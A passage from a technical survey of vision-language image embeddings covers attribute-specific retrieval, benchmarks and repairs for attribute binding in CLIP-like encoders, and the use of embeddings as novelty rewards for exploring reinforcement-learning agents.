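Comparing two image embeddings normally gives one similarity score that mixes everything they encode. *CLAY* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) restricts the comparison to one attribute without training. For "colour", a language model writes many short phrases about colours, and the text encoder embeds them. The method finds the 50 main directions in which these embeddings vary, projects both image embeddings onto those directions, and compares the projections. The original image embeddings don't change, so switching to another attribute requires no new pass through the image encoder.

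The test was to retrieve images that shared the chosen attribute. With SigLIP on rendered scenes, average precision rose from 20.0% to 73.2% for colour, from 18.6% to 26.1% for texture and from 13.0% to 22.7% for count. On photographs, it rose from 55.9% to 82.1% for cat breeds and from 46.7% to 57.9% for aircraft models.

Colour barely affected the ordinary similarity between the rendered scenes, but the embedding still encoded it in directions that could be identified with text phrases. If an agent uses similarity to decide whether a scene is new, its designer could use such directions to choose which changes matter. Object count remained hard to recover. The embedding may hardly encode it, or may encode it in directions that phrases about number don't cover.

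### Training changes that improve fine detail

One remedy the theory suggests is to make the captions depend on the detail. Ordinary captions are short, and CLIP's text encoder accepts only 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). In *VITRIX-CLIPIN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a VLM to write captions of about 300 tokens and adapted the text encoder to process them.

They also added hard negatives, which are wrong captions that are almost right. They took these from about 4 million image edits, each with a picture and caption from before and after a small change, such as a cat's bow tie turning from yellow to red. Their loss adds the "after" caption to the wrong answers for the "before" image, and vice versa, and does the same for images. The model therefore cannot reach a low loss by recognising only the cat. They report substantial gains on MMVP with no drop in general classification.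 Hard negatives made by swapping attributes between objects mainly address binding.

Region-level training teaches a model to match a phrase such as "red bow tie" with the part of the image it describes. FG-CLIP combines this with training on 1.6 billion long captions. In Jeon and colleagues' audit, FG-CLIP's base model scored higher than CLIP ViT-B/16 with text queries for hue (72.0% to 58.3%), pattern (49.6% to 42.5%) and shape (58.5% to 54.3%). The two models differ in too many ways to attribute these gains to region-level training alone.

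SigLIP 2 adds losses that supervise individual patches as well as the pooled embedding. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the six best combinations of encoder and language model all use SigLIP 2, and the best averages 55.0 across 11 benchmarks, compared with 49.8 for OpenAI's CLIP. Some of this lead comes from resolution. On questions about documents, one SigLIP 2 model scored 24.6 with images 384 pixels wide and 15.7 with images 224 pixels wide, which is close to CLIP's 14.2.

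The added losses did not consistently improve results with text queries. In the audit, SigLIP 2 did better than the SigLIP model of the same size class on shape (77.4% against 74.1%), but worse on pattern (67.6% against 71.8%) and much worse on hue (43.2% against 62.7%). DetailCLIP and SuperCLIP, which also add losses to sharpen fine detail, still showed a strong centre bias.

Another group of repairs uses an image generator. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, fed CLIP's embedding to a frozen generator and trained CLIP so that the generator could rebuild the picture. This is harder when the embedding omits a detail. Their training loss also keeps reconstructions of different images distinct. The table gives the percentage of MMVP-VLM pairs that each encoder matched correctly.

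| Kind of difference | CLIP | CLIP after repair | SigLIP | SigLIP after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Specific features | 13.3 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| State | 20.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 73.3 |
| Count | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Position | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Colour | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Structure | 20.0 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Written text | 6.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
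| Viewpoint | 13.3 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | 19.2 | 33.3 | 37.8 | 43.0 |

Colour and state improved in both encoders, but orientation and position did not improve in either. Replacing the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with the repaired CLIP raised the model's score on the MMVP questions from 24.7% to 31.3%. Improving an encoder's grasp of detail can make it worse at separating categories, though. GenHancer, an earlier generator-based method, averaged 31.8% on MMVP-VLM, almost the same as the repaired CLIP, but it lowered the accuracy with which CLIP's embeddings grouped ImageNet pictures by category from 0.53 to 0.26. Han and colleagues' version raised that accuracy to 0.66.

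Small gains on MMVP-VLM mean little because the test has only 135 pairs, so each pair counts for 0.74 points. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports gains of 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four pairs, from aligning three CLIP models with DINOv2's embeddings. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, repeated runs of one method on a small CLIP differed by about as much. Han and colleagues' 14-point gain for CLIP is much larger, at 19 pairs.

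### Reading through words or training a readout

A controller such as CLIP-RT, which compares the camera image with sentences, can fail on a distinction that its image embedding contains. Its designers can use labelled pictures to test whether an image query succeeds where the sentence fails. If it does, they can correct the sentence with a small number of labelled pictures. On one SigLIP 2 model, Jeon and colleagues got about 81% of the full gain with 32 images per value, but almost none with a single image. Scores for orientation and position remained low after every repair, so a better sentence probably won't be enough for those.

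A system that trains its own readout doesn't depend on wording, and if it uses patch features, it also avoids losing information to pooling. But a trained readout may not use everything the encoder provides. VLMs are trained readouts, and *Blinded by Language* reports that they recognise objects 10 to 15% less accurately than the image encoders inside them, although they are much better at counting and relations. A readout also learns only what its training examples require. If every drawer in a robot's demonstrations starts closed, the policy may not learn to detect an open one, even if the patch features show it clearly.

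## Tests of binding: which attribute belongs to which object

The tests so far have mostly concerned one object at a time. When there is a red cup and a blue plate on the table, binding also matters, and a bag-of-words encoder would not record which colour goes with which object.

The simplest test uses one image and two captions, such as "a red cup and a blue plate" and "a blue cup and a red plate". The model passes if the correct caption is more similar to the image than the other one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

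### Swap tests from 2022 and 2023

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 test cases, in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. In 28,748 of the cases, the captions swap two attributes, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time. When the captions swapped the two objects in a relation, as in "the dog is behind the tree" against "the tree is behind the dog", CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs.

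*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added a second image. Each of its 400 handmade examples has two photographs and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different order, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. The text score counts an example as solved if each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption. The image score requires each caption to be more similar to its own image than to the other image, and the group score requires both.

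| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

Guessing gives a group score of one in six because the two correct pairings must have the two highest of four similarities, and there are six ways to choose two out of four. CLIP can score below this, as it did on MMVP-VLM, by matching both captions to the same photograph. Suppose the first photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.29 with the other, while the second has 0.25 and 0.24. Each photograph is closer to its own caption, but the second caption is closer to the first photograph (0.29) than to its own (0.25), so the image score is zero.

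Some of these early tests had a serious flaw. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that rules for swapping or replacing words often produce nonsense captions, such as grass eating a horse, which a model can reject without seeing the picture. On 9 of 10 benchmark tasks, two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks its grammar, did better than all 17 CLIP models tested.

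For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible captions that were wrong, and people removed any that happened to fit the image. The researchers then selected examples so that the text-only models favoured the wrong caption as often, and as strongly, as the correct one, which lowered both models' scores to about 50%. On attribute swaps, OpenAI's CLIP models scored between 62% and 68%, the best of the 17 models scored 74.9%, and people scored 100%.

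The flaw had also made NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' version of CLIP fine-tuned with altered captions, look much better than it was. On swapped captions made by the old rules, NegCLIP scored 94.4%, compared with 68.8% for a CLIP fine-tuned without altered captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 75.3% and 70.8%. Most of the apparent gain had come from learning to recognize rule-made captions.

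### Scores on newer tests

Ordinary training has raised these scores very little. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) reports that SigLIP ViT-B/16 scores 71.5% on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps, lower than the best CLIP model of 2023.

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, October 2026) is a stricter version of the two-image test. In most earlier tests, the two pictures show different scenes, and on average 97% of their pixels differ. Delisle and Perona used an image generator to edit one detail of a scene, such as the colour of a tin, so only 8% of the pixels change. The benchmark has 1,776 pairs based on 80 scenes, and a person checked every pair. All 22 image-text encoders they tested scored at or below chance.

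Delisle and Perona conclude that much of the apparent progress on earlier benchmarks is an artefact of differences between the images. Those differences can't explain scores on the one-image swap test, which has no second image. CompoSET also measures more than binding. Only 350 of its pairs swap something between two objects. The rest change a single property, and an encoder can miss that change just because it has lost fine detail.

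*BindCLIP* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out a remaining flaw in SugarCrepe. It affects the pairs whose wrong caption adds a phrase to the correct one, not the swaps. In these 2,754 pairs the wrong caption is nearly always longer, and only 35 have captions of equal length, so a scorer that merely favours short captions does well.

### Binding within one kind of embedding

A low score on a swap test may mean that the embeddings don't record which colour belongs to which object, or that the image and text embeddings both record it but in ways that don't match. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used linear probes to distinguish these possibilities. For rendered scenes with two objects, they trained one probe per object to read its attribute from the image embedding alone. They trained other probes on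 caption embeddings. The table gives accuracy on test scenes, with the ordinary swap test in the last column.

| Scenes | Probe on images | Probe on captions | Matching image to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (CLEVR) | 96% | 100% | 58% |
| Animals (PUG:SPAR) | 99% | 99% | 53% |
| Animals, attributes independent of position (PUG:SPARE) | 95% | 100% | 50% |

The probes recover the pairing almost perfectly from either embedding, yet comparing the two embeddings works hardly better than a coin toss.

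A probe that could read both colours in the scene, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. This is a better baseline than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colours. Koishigarina and colleagues tested it directly by training encoders only to report which attributes were present. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for captions. Because the caption score is high even without training to bind, the image result (96% for CLIP against 66%) is stronger evidence that CLIP records which colour belongs to which object.

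The probes' accuracy on images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while their accuracy on captions stayed above 80%. Even so, CLIP's image embeddings supported a search that depends on binding. The researchers filled pictures with green spheres and red cubes, and added one red sphere to half of them. A linear classifier detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the picture, while text queries stayed at chance.

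An image embedding and a caption embedding can both encode which colour belongs to which object, yet their similarity can fail to distinguish the right caption from the swapped one. Suppose the image embedding is the sum of a part for the objects and colours present, with squared length 0.96, and a part for the pairing, which is plus or minus 0.2 times a unit vector *a*. The sign is plus for "red cube, blue sphere" and minus for "blue cube, red sphere". The caption embedding has the same first part, but its pairing part uses a different unit vector *b*. If *a*, *b* and the first part are all at right angles, the image has a similarity of exactly 0.96 with both captions. A probe on either embedding could still read the sign without error.

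Multiplying the caption's embedding by a matrix that turns *b* into *a* solves the problem. The correct caption then scores 0.96 + 0.04 = 1.00 and the swapped one 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix, leaving CLIP frozen and using swapped captions as extra wrong answers. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95% for the coloured shapes and from 50% to 94% for the animals in PUG:SPARE. Cosine similarities between the directions used by the image probes and caption probes rose from 0.09–0.20 before the correction to 0.65–0.78 after it.

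### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, asked what form this hidden information takes. They define binding by two conditions. A "concept" here is a single value, such as "red" or "cube", and an object is a combination of them. An encoder has concept recognition if every concept present in a scene scores higher than every absent one of the same type. It has object recognition if every object present scores higher than every absent combination:

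$$\min_{o \,\in\, \text{scene}} s(x, o) \;>\; \max_{o' \,\notin\, \text{scene}} s(x, o')$$

Here s(x, o) is the similarity between the image x and the query for object o. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, concept recognition requires "red" to score higher than "green", while object recognition requires "red cube" to score higher than "red sphere". A bag-of-words encoder can meet the first condition but not the second. Binding requires both, since an encoder that recognised "red cube" but not "red" or "cube" would be little use for ordinary queries.

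Uselis and colleagues then estimated a vector for each object by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contain it. They found that the embedding of a two-object scene is close to the sum of its objects' vectors:

$$f(x) \approx u_{o_1} + u_{o_2}$$

R² measures the fit as the share of the variation among embeddings that the sum reproduces. On PUG:SPARE, R² for CLIP's image embeddings was 0.75, or 0.84 with a separate average for each position in the scene. For DINOv2, the figures were 0.78 and 0.86. A network with random weights reached 0.47 and 0.53, so some of the additive structure comes from the architecture and the pictures. Training adds the rest, and it can do so without captions, since DINOv2 was trained without them.

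These sums explain why probes can recover the pairing. We can write the vector for a red cube as a vector for "red", a vector for "cube" and a remainder r that belongs to this particular combination:

$$u_{\text{red cube}} = u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + r_{\text{red cube}}$$

If we subtract the embedding of "blue cube, red sphere" from that of "red cube, blue sphere", all the vectors for single concepts cancel and only the remainders survive:

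$$r_{\text{red cube}} + r_{\text{blue sphere}} - r_{\text{blue cube}} - r_{\text{red sphere}}$$

If all the remainders were zero, the two scenes would have the same embedding. Kang and colleagues argue from this collision that CLIP-like spaces can't bind attributes to objects. In CLIP the remainders are small but not zero. On PUG:SPARE, concept vectors alone reproduce 71% of the variation among image embeddings, and object vectors reproduce 84%. In a related test, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from each scene's embedding. This reduced the accuracy of a concept probe from 94% to 5%, but that of an object probe only from 96% to 85%. Subtracting the object vectors reduced both to almost nothing.

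The object vectors also allow a scene to be edited by arithmetic. The researchers took the embedding of a scene, subtracted the vector for one object, added the vector for another that differed in one property, and checked whether the result was closest to the embedding of the intended scene. On the coloured shapes, this worked every time for CLIP and 89% to 95% of the time for DINOv2. With object vectors taken from pictures of a single object, CLIP still got 97%. DINOv2 did much worse on the animals (48% to 76%, against 86% to 94% for CLIP). So both kinds of encoder have the additive structure, but CLIP's is easier to edit cleanly in some scenes.

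### Rules for new combinations

An encoder with a general rule for combining "red" with "cube" could embed a red cube correctly even if it had never been trained on one. Uselis and colleagues tested whether CLIP's embeddings follow such a rule. They trained a small network to predict the embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, leaving some combinations out of the training. They then tested it on scenes made entirely of the missing combinations.

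Once the network had trained on over 30% of the objects, its predictions contained the right concepts more than 80% of the time, but they rarely contained the right objects. For image embeddings, object accuracy never exceeded 20%, even when the network was wide and had trained on most of the combinations. CLIP did better than DINOv2, and CLIP's text embeddings did slightly better than its image embeddings. Two other predictors, based on decision trees, gave a similar pattern.

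The remainder for a red cube therefore seems to be specific to red cubes, and can't easily be predicted from other red things and other cubes. Uselis and colleagues suggest that this is why image and text embeddings don't match. The two encoders would agree on a new combination if they followed the same simple rule, but might not if each learned separate vectors for separate combinations. The measurement may exaggerate the problem, because the predictor was trained to minimise its total error and could do fairly well while getting the remainders wrong, which are a small part of each embedding.

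This result seems to conflict with Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that a single matrix, which is a very simple rule, restored the match on new scenes. However, they state that their test on coloured shapes measures binding, not generalisation to new combinations. A matrix can align the vectors for combinations it was trained on without working for others.

Encoders of this kind can learn a general rule for binding, though. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of encoders from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects, and tested them only on objects left out of training. One encoder processed a whole scene and the other a single object or concept. Concept recognition generalised early. Object recognition started near the level of a word-bag encoder and then rose steeply. It needed about half of the possible objects in training when there were 400, and about 30% when there were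 2,500 or more. With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy went from below chance to almost perfect when the share in training rose from 30% to 40%.

The small predictor network worked well on these encoders, which suggests that they follow a simpler rule than CLIP does. The researchers fitted several formulas to find it. A plain sum of concept vectors captured the concepts but failed on the objects. Adding products repaired this, for example

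$$f(x) \approx \sum_{i}\left(u_{\text{colour}_i} + u_{\text{shape}_i}\right) + \sum_{i} v_{\text{colour}_i} \odot v_{\text{shape}_i}$$

where i runs over the objects, v is a second set of vectors and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To see why products help, replace each vector with a single number, +1 for red and cube, −1 for blue and sphere. "Red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" both add up to 0. The products give (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2 for the first scene and (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −2 for the second. Lo used the same kind of multiplication to construct a code that binds.

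A variant of the formula that multiplies across both objects fitted best. Among about 500 trained models, those that generalised better also fitted this variant better. When fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, it recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

The training in these experiments was much better suited to teaching binding than training on web captions. Its queries named single objects, so the loss rewarded object recognition directly, and the scenes systematically covered a third or more of all combinations. Uselis and colleagues mostly represented scenes as lists of symbols, although they report similar results for encoders trained on pixels. These experiments show that encoders that produce one vector per input can bind attributes to objects, but they don't show that more web data would be enough to teach them to.

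### Why web captions teach so little binding

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much an encoder needs word order for the task it is trained on. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and asked models to find each caption's image. Most models did only slightly worse. Cutting the images into pieces and rearranging the pieces also did little harm. This fits Lo's bound, under which learning binding lowers the loss by almost nothing when swapped captions are rare.

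Captions also tend to describe one main thing. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) describes a case where CLIP responds strongly to a motorcycle, treats the rider as part of it, and barely responds to "person". The paper attributes this to web captions, which reward an encoder for capturing the most prominent object along with its surroundings. If CLIP doesn't represent the rider separately, it can't link a red jacket to the rider. However, the evidence is a few heatmaps, and Koishigarina and colleagues' probes show that CLIP does keep two objects separate in simple scenes.

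### Repairs and their costs

Most repairs change the wrong answers used in training, how the two embeddings are compared, or the level of comparison. *ABE-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these repairs on attribute swaps. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix method is called LABCLIP.

| Method | What it changes | ARO attributes | SugarCrepe attribute swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
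| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Nothing | 61.9% | 64.9% |
| LABCLIP | Adds a matrix to the text side | 68.5% | 74.6% |
| NegCLIP | Fine-tunes both encoders on altered captions | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| CE-CLIP | Fine-tunes both encoders on altered captions | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| FG-CLIP | Trains on image regions and long captions | 64.7% | 71.0% |
| ABE-CLIP, applied to CLIP | Compares words with patches | 67.1% | 64.9% |
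| ABE-CLIP, applied to FG-CLIP | Compares words with patches | 84.5% | 82.0% |

Fine-tuning on altered captions can teach a model to recognize the alterations and little else. CE-CLIP, which was trained this way, beats SigLIP ViT-B/16 on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps (77.0% against 71.5%). But *No Hard Negatives Required* reports that CE-CLIP averages 58.4% on six attribute tests from SugarCrepe and its successor, SugarCrepe++, while SigLIP averages 66.8%. The two models also had different initial training, so altered captions may not fully explain the gap. The paper's own method trains on the concepts in each caption instead of on altered captions. The paper reports that this method gets the best results on almost every attribute test, without a loss in ordinary classification.

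LABCLIP's matrix is small, with 262,000 adjustable numbers compared with 151 million in the CLIP model it corrects, and existing image embeddings remain usable. It also raised the share of COCO captions for which CLIP ranked the right image first from 30% to 41%. However, it made classification of single objects slightly worse, and its benefit depends on the captions used to train it. Training on web captions raised the average score on SugarCrepe's swaps from 62% to only 68%, whereas training on COCO captions, which are closer to the test, raised it to 74%.

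ABE-CLIP needs no training. For each word, it finds the five most similar image patches and averages their similarities, so "red" can match the region that is red. It also shifts the embedding of each object's name towards that object's attribute and away from the other attributes in the caption. Together, the two changes raised FG-CLIP's accuracy on ARO attributes by about 20 points without harming ordinary retrieval. They helped plain CLIP much less, because its patches were never trained to match words. Zhang and colleagues chose one of the method's settings by searching on the test sets, so the reported gains may be somewhat overstated.

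Comparing words with patches is slower than comparing two stored vectors. With 196 patches, a ten-word caption requires 1,960 comparisons per image. This matters when searching millions of images but matters little for a robot processing a single camera image.

Access to patches doesn't produce binding by itself. Song and colleagues took the best-matching patches for each word without any further training, and every version scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. Matching each word separately allows "red" and "blue" to match the same patch. BindCLIP limits the total matching weight of each word and each patch, so a patch assigned to one word is less available to others. With CLIP frozen, this raised accuracy on ARO relations from 53.8% to 57.2% and on ARO attributes from 61.6% to 63.5%. The gain on SugarCrepe's attribute swaps was 3.2 points, but it could be due to chance.

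Song and colleagues then kept the budgets but erased which word matched which patch. Accuracy on relations fell by about one point, while accuracy on attributes rose by 0.9 points. The matching therefore helped with relations, but the gain on attributes came from elsewhere in the system.

Other recent methods are similarly uneven. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) adjusts the caption's score according to the image. It reaches 78.2% on ABC, a set of swapped attributes, which is 3.4 points above an earlier method, but it does worse on swapped objects and word order. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports gains over CLIP of 21.9 points on word order, 14.4 on relations and only 5.8 on attributes.

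### The red cup on the blue plate

Suppose a household robot is told to "put the red cup on the blue plate", and the table holds a red cup, a blue cup, a red plate and a blue plate. The same words also make "put the blue cup on the red plate", "put the blue plate on the red cup" and "put the red plate on the blue cup". A bag-of-words embedding, which ignores word order, is identical for all four instructions, so the robot would do the same thing each time and be right for only one. Better camera features wouldn't help, because the instruction's embedding doesn't distinguish the four. If the table held only one cup and one plate, the colours would be redundant, and a robot tested only on such tables could appear to understand them.

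CLIP's text embeddings hold more than a bag of words, since a probe can read from them which colour goes with which object. The swap tests show that a controller that picks the sentence most similar to the camera image can't use this information, but a policy trained on the text embeddings might learn to. If its demonstrations included blue cups and red plates but never a red cup, though, the policy would have to work out the vector for "red cup" from the vectors for other phrases, and Uselis and colleagues' predictors failed at that step.

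## Reinforcement learning experiments: embeddings as a source of reward

Embeddings can also help an agent whose policy never receives them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and designers can compute part of that reward from embeddings. Some designers reward the agent when its surroundings look new, and others when the camera image matches a sentence.

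### Why novelty bonuses lead to television static

Many tasks give no reward until the agent has finished them. An agent that starts with random actions may never reach the goal of a large maze, so it gets nothing to learn from. Designers often add an intrinsic reward for reaching something new:

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{new}}_t$$

Here β sets the weight of the bonus. In an environment with few states, the designer can count the visits n to each state and set the bonus to 1/√n, so it is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every frame would count as new.

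Another method rewards the agent for surprising observations. A second network predicts what the agent will observe next, and the bonus is the size of its error. In an unfamiliar room, the error starts high and falls as the network learns the room. The method fails when events are random, because the network can't learn to predict them. Suppose a display shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 at every step. An agent that watches the display keeps earning that bonus, while the bonus for exploring runs out.

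Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested this trap in a simulated maze of nine rooms where the only reward was at the goal. An agent without a bonus never found the goal, and agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still succeeded after long training.

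*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which fixes a network with random weights and trains a second network to reproduce its output for the current frame. The agent's bonus is the second network's error. The output to be reproduced depends only on the current frame, not on what comes next, so a display with two possible frames soon gives no bonus. An RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the best earlier methods without special help had found about half. Static is harder because its patterns are practically endless, so the second network keeps receiving frames it has not trained on. In the tests in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), RND's bonus was still highest at a noisy television, and the RND agent did no better than an agent without any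 bonus.

The bonus therefore depends on which frames count as the same. Burda and colleagues argued that features for this purpose should be compact, leaving out irrelevant details, and sufficient, keeping everything important. Freezing the encoder also prevents changes in the features from shifting the bonus.

### Playroom, City and the caption oracle

Tam and colleagues expected language to be both compact and sufficient, and tested this in two simulated 3D environments. Playroom is a randomly generated house full of everyday objects. In its lift and put tasks, the agent is in one room with three to five objects of random size and colour, and must pick one up or put it on something, such as a tray. In the find task, it searches three to five rooms for a teddy bear or a rubber duck hidden among other things. City is a town 270 metres on a side with no task, so the agent gets only the novelty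 bonus. The researchers divide the map into 1,024 squares and count how many the agent enters in an episode.

The experiments used two kinds of novelty bonus. One, a simplified version of Never Give Up (NGU), measures novelty within an episode. It stores embeddings of earlier observations and gives a larger bonus the farther the current embedding is from its nearest stored neighbours. NGU's usual embedding comes from a network trained to predict which action led from one frame to the next, so it mostly captures what the agent can affect. The other, Random Network Distillation (RND), measures novelty over the whole of training.

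A program called the caption oracle reads the simulator's internal state and writes a caption for each scene. In Playroom, it lists what is visible and states whether and how the agent is interacting with an object. In City, it generally names what the agent is looking at, which doesn't reveal where the agent is.

Using RND on these captions instead of on images, the agent learned the lift task 33% faster, and it had solved the put task by the time the image version began to learn. That might only show that coarse descriptions help, because many different images share one caption. To separate coarseness from meaning, Tam and colleagues trained a network to write the oracle's caption for each image, and used its error as the bonus. They then built a control with the same captions in the wrong places:

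- A fixed random network turns each image into a single number.
- The researchers cut the range of that number into intervals and assign one of the real captions to each interval.
- They choose the widths so that every caption occurs about as often as before.

If a caption about a red cup had described 5% of the frames, 5% of the frames would still get that caption, but few of those frames would show a red cup.

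The control learned the lift task faster than RND on images, so coarseness alone helped. It failed on put and find, where the version with true captions did well. This is the paper's best evidence that the meaning of the groups matters. But true captions had an advantage, because a caption that reports whether the agent is holding something is already close to what the lift and put tasks reward. Grouping frames by the visual similarity that an encoder like DINO learns would also have been a harder test than random grouping. And Tam and colleagues list the same training settings for both versions on the find task, so the control may not have been tuned separately.

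### Frozen image encoders in place of the oracle

Few environments have a caption oracle, so Tam and colleagues replaced it with frozen image encoders from CLIP and from ALM, a similar model that DeepMind trained contrastively on image-text pairs. The encoder embeds each camera image, and NGU computes novelty from distances between embeddings.

Sample efficiency, or how quickly an agent learns from experience, improved by 50 to 70% on lift and put and by 18 to 38% on find, depending on the encoder. These ranges include agents with oracle captions, but in Playroom the image encoders did about as well as the oracle. Replacing RND's random target network with a frozen ALM encoder made learning on the find task 41% faster.

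In City, the oracle had a clear lead.

| What NGU compares | Squares entered per episode |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| NGU's usual embedding | 83 |
| Image embedding from an ImageNet classifier | 111 |
| Image embedding from CLIP | 153 |
| Image embedding from ALM | 162 |
| Oracle caption, embedded by CLIP | 225 |
| Oracle caption, embedded by ALM | 241 |
| The agent's true map square | 539 |

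NGU covered almost twice as much area with the image-text encoders as with its usual embedding, and up to 2.9 times as much with the oracle captions. An agent that knew its own position covered far more than either, which is unsurprising in a test that measures only coverage.

The ImageNet classifier is the only comparison with another pretrained image encoder, and it accounts for 28 of the 70 squares that CLIP's image encoder added. In Playroom it helped somewhat with lifting and putting but hurt exploration on the find task. Tam and colleagues suggest that a network trained to name one object per picture does poorly in cluttered rooms, whereas captions describe whole scenes. But ImageNet is also much smaller and less varied than the web collections behind CLIP and ALM. The experiments included no self-supervised encoder, although DINO had appeared the year before. In the controlled training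 runs, DINO nearly matched CLIP on general object recognition when both were trained on the same images, so it is hard to credit CLIP's advantage over the ImageNet classifier to captions.

Tam and colleagues did rule out one other explanation, that the pretrained embeddings help merely because they stay fixed. When they froze NGU's usual embedding from a fully trained agent and gave it to a new agent, the new agent learned no faster. They also found it crucial to store the pretrained embeddings only at every eighth step, whereas NGU's usual embedding worked at least as well when stored at every step. A replication that missed this detail could easily fail.

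The policy never sees these embeddings. It trains its own small image network from scratch, and the pretrained encoder is a separate component that the finished agent doesn't need. So the experiments measure whether distances between embeddings tend to grow when something worth exploring happens, not whether a policy could read the position of a cup from the embeddings. An encoder that confuses left with right could do well here, because a mirror-image arrangement of a room is seldom worth exploring.

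### Language and CLIP novelty in grid worlds

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (Mu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) used MiniGrid, a set of simple two-dimensional mazes, and MiniHack, a set of tasks from the computer game NetHack. Both supply text messages about events, such as "you kill the minotaur!". Most messages are useless for the task, and an agent that got a fixed reward for every message failed to learn. Mu and colleagues instead added language to two existing exploration methods. In one, a second network sets goals for the agent, and they replaced the original map-coordinate goals with messages. The other rewards moving from familiar to less familiar states, and they added a bonus for unfamiliar messages. Over 13 tasks, the language versions did 47% and 85% better than the originals.

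They then replaced each message with an arbitrary number. This keeps the grouping, since the same event always gets the same number, but removes any sign that "go to the red door" resembles "go to the blue door". The goal-setting method did 32% better with real words than with numbers, while the familiarity method showed no significant difference. Tam and colleagues' control, which kept the words but scrambled the groups, hurt performance far more. The two controls suggest that most of the benefit comes from deciding which situations count as the same, and less from knowing how similar two descriptions are, so an agent with perfect categories and no words might explore nearly as well.

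The other group used CLIP. Gupta, Karkus and colleagues (2022), in *Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, paid the agent for changing what CLIP's image encoder returned:

$$r^{\text{new}}_t = \frac{\lVert \text{clip}(o_{t+1}) - \text{clip}(o_t)\rVert}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here o is the image at each step and N counts the visits to the new state in the current episode. Without the count, an agent could keep collecting reward by moving back and forth between two very different views. An existing method, RIDE, uses the same formula with an embedding it learns during training. Gupta and colleagues report that CLIP did significantly better on six of nine MiniGrid tasks, even though MiniGrid's coloured squares look nothing like web photographs.

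One of their tasks comes close to testing the television argument. They added a ball that changed colour whenever the agent took a certain action. The CLIP agent needed 7 million frames to learn without the ball and 19 million with it, while RIDE needed 15 million and 20 million. CLIP's speed advantage almost disappeared, perhaps because people mention colours in captions and the encoder therefore registers each change. People would caption different frames of static the same way, but they would change the caption when a red ball turned blue.

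The CLIP agent also learned to collect the bonus without exploring. In the largest mazes it moved from cell to cell within its field of view, which changed the image slightly each time, and ran out of time before reaching the goal. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by computing the bonus from a picture of the whole maze while still giving the policy only the partial view, but a robot in an unfamiliar house would have no equivalent picture.

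Andres and Del Ser (2024) repeated the comparison in *Fostering Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning with Pretrained Foundation Models*. They gave RIDE a compact code listing the type, colour and state of the object in each cell, instead of the raw images that Gupta and colleagues used. The table shows how many million steps each method needed to reach the best policy when the bonus used the whole maze.

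| Task | RIDE | CLIP novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Seven small rooms | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Seven larger rooms | Did not learn | 2.8 |
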